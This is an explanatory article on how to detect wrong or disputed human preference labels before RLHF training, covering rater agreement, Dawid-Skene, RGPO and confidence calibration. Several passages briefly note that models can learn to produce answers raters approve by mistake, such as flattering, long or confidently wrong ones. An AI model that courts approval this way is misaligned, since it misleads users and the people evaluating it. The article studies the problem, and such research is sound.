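# Detecting where human feedback is unreliable before training on it

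## What makes human feedback unreliable, and what would it take to detect it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Developers use it for qualities that they cannot easily write down as rules, such as helpfulness or safety. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, producing a preference label. Some labels are wrong, and a model that trains on them can learn to give the kind of answer that raters approved by mistake. Detecting unreliable feedback means finding the wrong labels before training, or at least the kinds of case in which raters often go wrong.

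*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes RLHF in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions. They collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Then they train the language model further to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the labels without a reward model, but it depends on the labels just as much. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Developers still use human judgement mostly where no such check exists, which is also where wrong labels are hardest to spot.

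### From one comparison to a score

In 2022 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a set of preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers produced the labels by chatting with a model and choosing which of two replies to continue with at each turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

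In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) reproduce an exchange from the dataset in which a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One reply recommends a large dog bed, perhaps a throw pillow, and some toys. The other suggests talking with the dog and letting it tell the owner what it needs. The crowdworker chose the second reply. The choice may have been a joke or a misclick, but the reason can't be recovered from the label, which records only which reply was chosen.

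A reward model has to turn many such bits into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) across all pairs. For the dog's Christmas present, this raises the conversation's score and lowers the bed's.

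A single wrong label does little harm among many thousands, but a mistake that most raters make can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose, hypothetically, that careful, well-informed raters would choose A over B 80% of the time. With enough labels, the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B approaches ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39 in A's favour. If one label in ten then flips at random, A's share falls to 74% and the gap to about 1.05, so A still scores higher. Now suppose instead that B contains a confident false claim which most raters cannot recognise, and 70% of them choose B. The gap becomes −0.85, and the reward model scores the false answer higher. Collecting ten times as many labels from similar raters would only estimate the wrong value more precisely, because the formula has no term for mistakes that raters make regularly.

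The random flip is an independent error: one rater making it doesn't change the chance that other raters make it on the same item. The false claim produces a shared error (also called a correlated error), which many raters make on the same item for the same reason. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the distinction in Bradley-Terry terms. Independent deviations centred on a stable preference behave like noise, whereas a persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging. The paper hypothesizes, without measurements, that stress among raters causes such a shift, but the algebra holds whatever the cause.

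Even random errors do more harm than they appear to, and a developer may not notice them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on the Anthropic data after swapping a share of the labels at random. With 10% of labels swapped, pairwise accuracy (how often the model scores the preferred response higher) fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap halved once 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The damage also depended heavily on which labels were swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Raters are most likely to err on close comparisons, where errors do the most damage, so a developer can't predict the damage from the overall error rate alone.

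### Slips, ignorance, shared bias and taste

A rater can miss the best answer through carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a 2025 paper on variation in human labels, classes labels as errors when people assign them for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or technical trouble with the interface. Slips of attention are mostly independent of one another, but an ambiguous instruction can mislead a whole workforce.

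Being careful does not help raters when they lack the knowledge to judge a response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. A rater who does not know the mathematics sees a fluent answer that names a respected algorithm. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only honest responses, but people can follow this instruction only when they recognise a falsehood. Raters are likely to share such mistakes, because people who lack the same knowledge tend to find the same wrong answer plausible.

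Raters can also share biases that have little to do with knowledge. Zhang and colleagues note from earlier work that raters in aggregate prefer longer responses, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence that raters favour responses that agree with the user's views. These preferences lead to errors when raters reward length or flattery instead of the quality they were supposed to judge.

Taste is the only one of these that is not an error. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model gave a 356-word response and another gave a 53-word response. Some people want the longer response's list of considerations and others want the short reply, and neither group is mistaken. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples in two datasets with several raters per pair. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like verbosity,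 complexity or an underspecified prompt. A developer who deletes such labels as noise loses information about what people want.

Differences in taste are not always easy to separate from other causes of disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These raters interpret the question differently, and the remedy is a better question. The paper also describes "non-attitudes", responses that reflect no taste and that people give only because the task demands one, for instance when they must rate a routine greeting.

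### What a second look at Anthropic's labels found

Early agreement figures gave reason to doubt human feedback, though they don't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. Bai and colleagues did not filter crowdworkers on label quality, and found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, screened their labellers with a test and reported that the labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. When Wu showed pairs from the Anthropic data to 50 new participants, their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

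Yeh and colleagues tried to separate them by looking at individual pairs. They assembled a committee of eight publicly available reward models with high scores on the RewardBench leaderboard and counted how many agreed with each human label. For 7% of the Anthropic data no model agreed, and for another 19% only one to three did. The researchers then took 160 pairs, half from the helpful part of the dataset and half from the harmless part, and asked three members of their own laboratory to relabel them and write down their reasoning. For each pair, these annotators could say that the originally chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good, or both were bad. Much like the original crowdworkers, they received no strict definition of "better". A majority vote settled each case.

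The majority contradicted the original label on 25% of the pairs and found both responses bad on another 25%. Under 5% of the pairs had no majority. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

Those shares come from a sample that overrepresents doubtful labels, so they aren't error rates for the whole dataset. Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of four groups, based on whether zero, one to three, four to seven, or all eight reward models agreed with the label. The two doubtful groups, with three or fewer agreeing models, make up half the sample but only 26% of the data. Contradicted labels were more common in these groups, so a random sample would probably have contained fewer of them.

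The explanations that the annotators wrote are the more useful result. From them the researchers identified six sources of unreliability, and worked out how often each occurred in three kinds of problem case:

| Source of unreliability | All eight reward models and the annotators' majority contradict the label | Annotators find both responses bad | Annotators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
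| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective query, such as a travel recommendation | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria, such as a direct answer against a clarifying question | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

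Only mislabelling is clearly the rater's mistake. Subjective queries, criteria and thresholds mostly reflect taste or vague instructions. Where both responses are bad, the task is at fault, because the original interface forced raters to choose one, for example between two replies that both explained how to cheat in an exam. The table also suggests that mistakes and disputes occur in different places, since mislabelling accounts for most of the cases where everyone else contradicts the label and almost none of the cases where annotators disagree with each other.

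Shared bias is an important omission from the study's six sources, and this design could hardly have revealed it. If the three annotators had the same bias as the crowdworker, they would have confirmed the label. The reward models might also have missed the bias, since they too learned from preference data. The labels also date from 2022, and Anthropic expected the quality of its workforce to have improved as the project went on, so the proportions describe this dataset and not current practice in general.

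### Flags, and what to do with them

A flag marks feedback that some signal has made suspect. It can apply to a single label, as when a committee of reward models votes against that label. It can also apply to a rater. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the correct labels from the same noisy feedback. Or it can apply to a region, a recognisable kind of case that raters often get wrong, such as questions of number theory. Flagging a rater casts suspicion on their correct labels as well as their wrong ones. Flagging a region can cover cases that nobody has labelled yet, but someone has to define the region first.

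Yeh and Li (2025) stress in *Clean First, Align Later*, a comparison of 13 cleaning methods, that finding suspect feedback is a separate decision from how to treat it. A developer can exclude a flagged label, downweight it, or send the item to a more capable judge and use that verdict instead. Downweighting multiplies the label's term in the training loss by some w between 0 and 1, so that the pair contributes −w · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Some of the methods Yeh and Li test flip the label, which is riskier because a false alarm then turns a correct label into a wrong one. Whether any of these treatments yields a better model depends on the method and the data.

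Precision and recall measure how well a flag identifies wrong labels. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that are flagged. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a flag marks 150 labels, 90 of them wrong, its precision is 90/150, or 60%, and its recall is 90/200, or 45%. Excluding the flagged labels leaves 850 labels with 110 errors, which lowers the error rate from 20% to about 13% but also discards 60 correct labels. Flagging all 1,000 labels would give perfect recall and 20% precision, but excluding them would leave no training data.

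The kind of error that remains also matters. Suppose 120 of the 200 errors were slips and 80 came from one shared misconception, and the flag found 85 of the slips but only 5 of the shared mistakes. The cleaned data would then contain 35 slips and 75 shared mistakes. There would be fewer errors, but most of them would now pull the reward model in the same direction.

This arithmetic assumes that someone knows which 200 labels are wrong. Yeh and Li define an incorrect label as one that favours a response although the other is "genuinely preferable". Applying that definition requires a reference judgement, meaning a slower, better informed or objective check against which to score the rater. Tests can supply one for a piece of code, and a moment's thought is enough for the dog's Christmas present, but medical or legal advice may take an expert an hour. A developer who could get an expert's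 verdict on every item would train on those verdicts and have no need of flags. In practice, the developer can get reference judgements for a sample at most, and must guess about the rest from signals that are easier to collect.

Spending more money does not always make feedback more reliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, a 2026 study, found that specialists disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and averaging their scores could not resolve the disagreement. An accidental misclick on such an item is still an error. But when experts' philosophies lead them to opposite judgments of a response, there is no agreed answer to check a rating against, so a flag's precision, the share of flagged ratings that are actually wrong, has no definite value.

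## What does disagreement between raters reveal?

The easiest way to look for wrong labels without a reference judgement is to ask a second person. If one response really is better and two raters choose differently, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose each rater errs on 20% of comparisons, independently of the other. They will disagree on 32% of comparisons. Flagging the first rater's labels on these comparisons catches 80% of that rater's errors (the recall), but only 50% of the flagged labels are wrong (the precision), because the second rater is at fault just as often and the two votes don't show who erred. Both raters err on another 4% of comparisons, and the flag misses those errors.

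That calculation favors the method, since it assumes that every pair has a better response and that raters never make the same mistake. Even so, a third of the data is suspect, and the developer can't tell which rater to believe. Adding more raters and estimating how reliable each one is both help.

### Agreement, kappa and entropy

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Raters who guess also agree some of the time, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

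κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance term depends on how often each rater uses each label. If both raters choose the first response half the time, they will agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs. An observed agreement of 70% then gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, so the raters achieve 40% of the possible improvement over chance. Raw agreement overstates reliability more when one label dominates. Two people who each call 90% of responses safe would agree on 82% by chance, so a raw agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. If chance agreement is 50%, the 72.6% agreement that OpenAI reported among its labellers in 2022 gives a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers gives 0.26.

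Kappa describes a whole dataset. To find suspect items, a developer can compute the entropy of the votes on each one:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of raters who gave label k. With four raters, a 4–0 vote has an entropy of 0 bits, a 3–1 vote has 0.81 bits, and a 2–2 vote has 1 bit. Four votes give only a coarse measurement of disagreement. Raters who independently pick the better response 80% of the time will still split 2–2 on 15% of items.

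Public datasets with several votes per pair are rare, and most of the research uses two, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses with four verdicts each. Raters chose the better response or declared a tie, and recorded whether their preference was slight or significant and how confident they were. They came from the recruitment platform Prolific and included both ordinary raters and subject experts. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters, while *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* counts 227. For HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, roughly 1,000 crowdworkers scored responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, with three to five people scoring each pair. Researchers infer a rater's preference from the difference between that rater's scores for the two responses.

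Agreement between raters is low in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues measured it with a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, and obtained 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favoured opposite responses and at least one rater expressed more than a slight preference. A developer who excluded all these pairs would lose a large part of the data.

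### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates and the correct answers together, from nothing but the observers' answers. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has a true label that nobody observes, and that each rater has a fixed error table. The table gives the probability of each answer the rater might record, for each possible true label. A hypothetical rater who avoids taking sides might have this one:

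| True verdict | Rater answers "A" | Rater answers "tie" | Rater answers "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tie | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| B is better | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Knowing either the error tables or the true labels would make it easy to work out the other. The method starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, uses it to fill in the tables, then uses the tables to infer the labels again, and repeats.

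The first step computes how likely each label is to be the true one, given the votes. For each label, it multiplies the label's overall frequency by the probability that each rater would have answered as they did if that label were true. Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, A and B are equally common, and ties don't occur. The first rater chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is better, the first rater is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be the better answer, so it gets a probability of 80% even though the majority chose B.

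The second step updates the error tables, counting each vote as correct in proportion to the probability the first step gave it. Suppose the first rater has labelled five items, and the current probabilities that those labels are right are 0.80, 0.95, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.60. Their average, about 0.85, replaces the rater's earlier accuracy of 0.9. If the other two raters stay at 0.6, the next round gives A odds of only about 2.5 to 1. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round's estimates fit the observed votes at least as well as the previous round's, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

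The method scores a rater's accuracy by their agreement with labels it has inferred from other raters' votes, without using any reference judgement. It also multiplies the probabilities as if raters' errors were independent once the true label is fixed, so raters who share a mistake can raise one another's scores.

Differences in item difficulty also cause problems. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that Dawid-Skene has no term for difficulty, so a rater who happens to receive hard items can look careless. The alternative GLAD model gives each item a difficulty and each rater a single ability score, but it assumes that raters err equally in every direction. It could not represent the rater in the table, who mistakes a clear winner for a tie three times as often as for a loser.

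### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies Dawid-Skene to preference labels. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first infers a verdict for every pair and discards the pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie. It then weights each remaining pair in the training loss according to how much the reliable raters agreed.

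A rater's reliability score is the average of the three correct entries in their error table. The hypothetical rater above would score 0.63, and someone who answered without looking would score 0.33. On MultiPref, scores averaged 0.646 and mostly lay between 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers attribute the few scores below 0.4 to people who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would therefore dismiss newcomers as well as bad raters.

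The HelpSteer2 scores are harder to interpret because the dataset doesn't identify raters. The researchers used each vote's position in the list instead, which grouped about 1,000 people into six "annotators" with scores from 0.479 to 0.699. Different people filled the same position on different items, so the scores can't identify a bad rater. The researchers acknowledge that using positions this way may add noise.

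RGPO weights each pair of answers by how much its raters agree. It counts each vote for A or B in proportion to the rater's reliability and calculates the entropy H of the votes. The agreement score is s = 1 − H, and the weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With the default λ of 1, an even split gets a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88, so disputed pairs keep more than half the weight of undisputed ones. In one example, four raters split evenly over two answers about keeping food warm, and RGPO still picked a winner and kept the pair.

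The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with ordinary DPO and with DPO plus RGPO. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder ones. In both benchmarks, the win rate is how often another language model, acting as judge, picks the trained model's answer over an older GPT-4 model's. The AlpacaEval figures here are "length-controlled", which means they correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

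| Training data | Model | AlpacaEval 2: untrained / DPO / with RGPO | Arena-Hard: untrained / DPO / with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama | 30.3% / 35.6% / 38.3% | 36.9% / 43.7% / 46.6% |
| MultiPref | Qwen | 49.1% / 50.8% / 52.0% | 74.4% / 78.2% / 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 30.3% / 28.8% / 31.8% | 36.9% / 35.0% / 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | 49.1% / 44.3% / 46.4% | 74.4% / 74.8% / 76.9% |

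("Untrained" means before any training on these preference labels.)

RGPO improved on plain DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, and four of the gains were statistically significant. But training Llama on HelpSteer2 with plain DPO made it worse than the untrained model on both benchmarks, and RGPO did little more than reverse the decline. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that is sensitive to bad data. On HelpSteer2, RGPO raised the SimPO-trained Llama's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the untrained model's 31.6%.

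The paper also tested the parts of the method separately, using Llama and MultiPref, and compared them with a simpler filter based on raters' own confidence:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO after removing low-confidence votes | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO weights without the inferred verdicts | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO verdicts without the weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
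| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the inferred verdicts, which differ from a simple vote mainly in having more ties. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Because RGPO discards ties, the MultiPref training set shrank by 19%, from 9,177 pairs to 7,424. The researchers present a drop of about 19% in Llama's DPO training time as an efficiency gain, but any training set with 19% fewer pairs would produce a similar drop.

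This makes it hard to tell why RGPO works. It may correct wrong verdicts, as the accurate rater did in the 4-to-1 example, or it may just remove the most disputed pairs. The paper cites the confidence comparison as evidence that the gains are "not simply due to removing low-confidence samples". But the confidence filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 votes, or 4%, while RGPO removed a fifth of the pairs. A fairer test would discard the 1,753 extra pairs with the highest vote entropy and train on the rest with ordinary majority labels.

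The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Changing λ from 2.5 to 3 moved the length-controlled score by 2.7 points, about as much as RGPO's whole advantage over DPO. Every value of λ the researchers tried beat plain DPO on both measures in the table, so the direction of the effect looks more dependable than its size. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and trained only small add-on layers, so it is unclear whether larger models would benefit.

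A more basic limit is that language models judged success. Nobody compared the inferred labels with reference judgements, so the experiments give no precision or recall for RGPO's flags. The judges may also have their own preferences. When Zhang and colleagues ran Arena-Hard's judging prompt on MultiPref, the judge chose a winner for 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. A benchmark that scores disputed pairs as if they had a clear winner can reward a model for matching the judge's preferences.

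A second team obtained a similar improvement by a different route. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate rater reliability from the language model's own predictions, so their method can work with a single vote per pair. Suppose that the model under training gives the response that a rater chose only a 20% chance of being better. If the rater's estimated reliability is 0.6, the probability that the label is right is

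(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

The same label from a rater with a reliability of 0.95 would get a weight of 0.83. Training then pulls the model towards the recorded choice with the label's weight and towards the opposite choice with the remainder, so a label weighted 0.27 pulls mostly towards the opposite choice. On MultiPref, this raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%, again with a language model as judge.

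Cao and colleagues checked their reliability estimates by adding random errors to copies of a dataset and using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. The estimates closely followed the true error rates. But random errors are the easiest kind to detect, and the researchers warn that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust wrong labels.

### Discarding the outlier

NVIDIA's later datasets use a simpler rule. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to rate each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three votes closest to one another and excluded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would exclude the pair. The rule excluded 10% of pairs. In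 *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to a larger set of over 40,000 pairs, drawing on more than 6,400 raters, some of them specialists in science, programming or particular languages.

A filter that removes dissenting votes must raise agreement whether or not the dissenters were wrong, so the rise is not evidence that the labels became more accurate. In the 2024 dataset, the filter raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and also excluding pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3's weighted kappa, also computed after filtering, is 0.890. Its stricter recruitment may well have improved its labels, but that figure can't show by how much.

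The rule also becomes more lenient as the number of raters grows. Among five votes, at least three must favour the same response, and three votes on the same side can span at most two points. The filter therefore always keeps a pair with five valid votes, even if all five people voted at random. It also deletes a −3 when the other votes are 2, 2 and 1, whether that rater was careless or had noticed a bug that the others missed.

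### Looking for disagreement with one label per item

Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so disagreement can't be counted directly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, try to infer it from patterns across many pairs. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the rater's instructions, or a lapse of attention.

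They prove that, with hidden context, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats an alternative. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. If including information about grants for poorer students makes a response one unit less useful to 80% of customers and ten units more useful to the other 20%, it adds 1.2 units of usefulness on average. But four in five labels favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score it lower. Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, and the paper proves that no algorithm can always recover average usefulness from such data.

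Distributional preference learning replaces each response's single score with a range of scores. In the simpler version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability of a choice is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are one point apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, it should win only 64%. A single pair can't distinguish a wide spread from a small gap between the means. But if responses of a certain kind often lose to poor alternatives and often beat good ones, a wide spread explains those results better than any single score could.

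Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried this on artificial data in which a hidden coin toss changed the value of some options, and the method assigned those options a high variance. They then used Anthropic's 2022 data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. To measure hidden context, they calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the responses explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 when they mixed the two sets without saying which was which.

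The method could therefore detect that a dataset mixed two incompatible instructions. Picking out individual disputed pairs is harder. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where the votes show which pairs divided people. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen one that people agreed on. Guessing would score 50%, and the method scored 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, it predicted which response people preferred with 53% accuracy, compared with 66% for an ordinary reward model.

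Zhang and colleagues did better with a version that learns from the full set of votes, including ties and the strength of each preference. It detected disputed pairs at 62% and 58% without losing accuracy. Another variant, which predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These figures are modest for a method meant to flag disputed pairs, and the better ones require several raters per pair in the training data. A high variance also doesn't identify the cause, because careless labelling and sincere differences of opinion both count as hidden context.

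### When the dissenter isn't wrong

All of these methods treat disagreement as a symptom of something wrong with the label. Zhang and colleagues dispute this. They read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes, and three of them then classified 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
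| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or nonsense in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt in HelpSteer2 is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Only the last row of the table covers cases where one rater probably missed something that another noticed. If those were the only mistaken labels, and we flagged every disputed pair, at most a quarter of the flagged pairs would contain a mistake.

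When raters disagree in this way, Dawid-Skene can score some of them as inaccurate. If 60% of raters always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the longer one, the method will tend to take the majority's choice as the truth and estimate the minority's accuracy at far below one half. In a two-way choice, a vote from a rater with an estimated accuracy of 0.1 counts as strong evidence for the response they rejected. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports a milder form of this in two sets of safety ratings, where Dawid-Skene treated legitimate minority views as incompetence and shifted its estimates towards "unsafe". The paper adds that this departure from the raw votes doesn't prove that the raw votes were right.

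There are good replies to the objection. Zhang and colleagues worked out the causes by reading the prompts and responses afterwards, and it is easy to find a plausible reason for a split even when one vote was a misclick. Their classifiers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.59. Also, some votes that aren't mistakes still don't express a taste worth preserving. Some are non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that others reflect weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked.

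Downweighting a disputed pair can also make sense when both sides are sincere, because an ordinary reward model becomes more confident about such pairs than the votes justify. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's averaged scores. It scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. For disputed pairs the gap was 1.22, larger than a tie would warrant. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs or handling them separately, which is close to what RGPO does when it labels them as ties. The remaining disagreement is over whether to penalize the raters who dissented.

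What disagreement reveals depends on what the developer wants the labels to record. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who apply the designers' standards, raters who supply evidence about facts or a population's preferences, and raters who have a right to decide the matter themselves. HelpSteer3's raters were told to check that code had enough comments and followed established style. A programmer who votes against well-commented code because they sincerely dislike comments has made a mistake by that standard, and it is fair to lower their reliability score. But if the developer is sampling programmers to learn what they like, the same vote is correct, and lowering the score makes the data worse.

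## Do a rater's confidence, consistency and expertise show which labels to trust?

When a pair has only one vote, a developer can still use information about the rater who cast it. Raters can report how sure they are, and they can be checked for consistency by judging the same item twice without noticing. Some also know more about the subject than others. Collecting this information usually costs less than paying a second rater for every item.

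### Confidence, strength and calibration

MultiPref's raters reported confidence and strength of preference separately, and one can be high while the other is low. A rater can be certain that one recipe is slightly better than another, or can strongly prefer a legal answer while doubting their own grasp of the law. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a slight preference implies a small gap between the scores, so other competent raters will often choose the other response even if nobody has made a mistake. Low confidence is a more direct sign that the label may be wrong.

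A rater's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the rater is right. Of the labels that a calibrated rater gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts judgements into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |conf(B_m) − acc(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of judgements in bin m, N is the total number of judgements, and conf and acc are the average confidence and accuracy in the bin. Suppose a rater reports 90% confidence on 60 labels and gets 45 of them right, then reports 60% on another 40 and gets 24 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

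A rater's confidence can be well calibrated without helping to identify errors. A rater who is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every label has an ECE of zero, but the reports don't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. That takes discrimination, which researchers often measure with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. A developer who only wants to flag the least confident labels needs a high AUC. One who uses confidence as a weight in the training loss also needs good calibration, because otherwise overconfident raters will have too much influence.

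### What makes people confident in an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both quantities in people who were judging answers from language models. Each of the 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions, and others judged trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old models. The researchers picked questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

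In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. Participants' AUC was between 0.589 and 0.602, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.746 to 0.781, so they contained information about likely mistakes that participants couldn't get from the explanations.

Confidence with an AUC of 0.59 is a poor way to flag wrong labels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, confidence in right and wrong labels follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and a developer flags the 150 least confident labels. About 43 of those would be wrong, for a precision of 29% and a recall of 22%. Flagging 150 labels at random would catch 30 wrong ones, and using a signal with an AUC of 0.75 would catch about 73.

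The second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Participants were more confident when the explanation was long or began with a phrase like "I am sure". But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was. The researchers attributed this difference to chance.

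If preference raters react in the same way, their confidence partly measures how persuasive the responses are. Filtering out low-confidence labels would then keep many labels where a long, assertive and wrong answer persuaded the rater. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have contributed to the problem by training models to write the detailed explanations that raters prefer, but they did not test this. Preference raters may also react differently from the study's participants, who judged single answers and estimated the chance that the model was right, not that their own choice was right. A rater comparing two responses may notice a contradiction between them.

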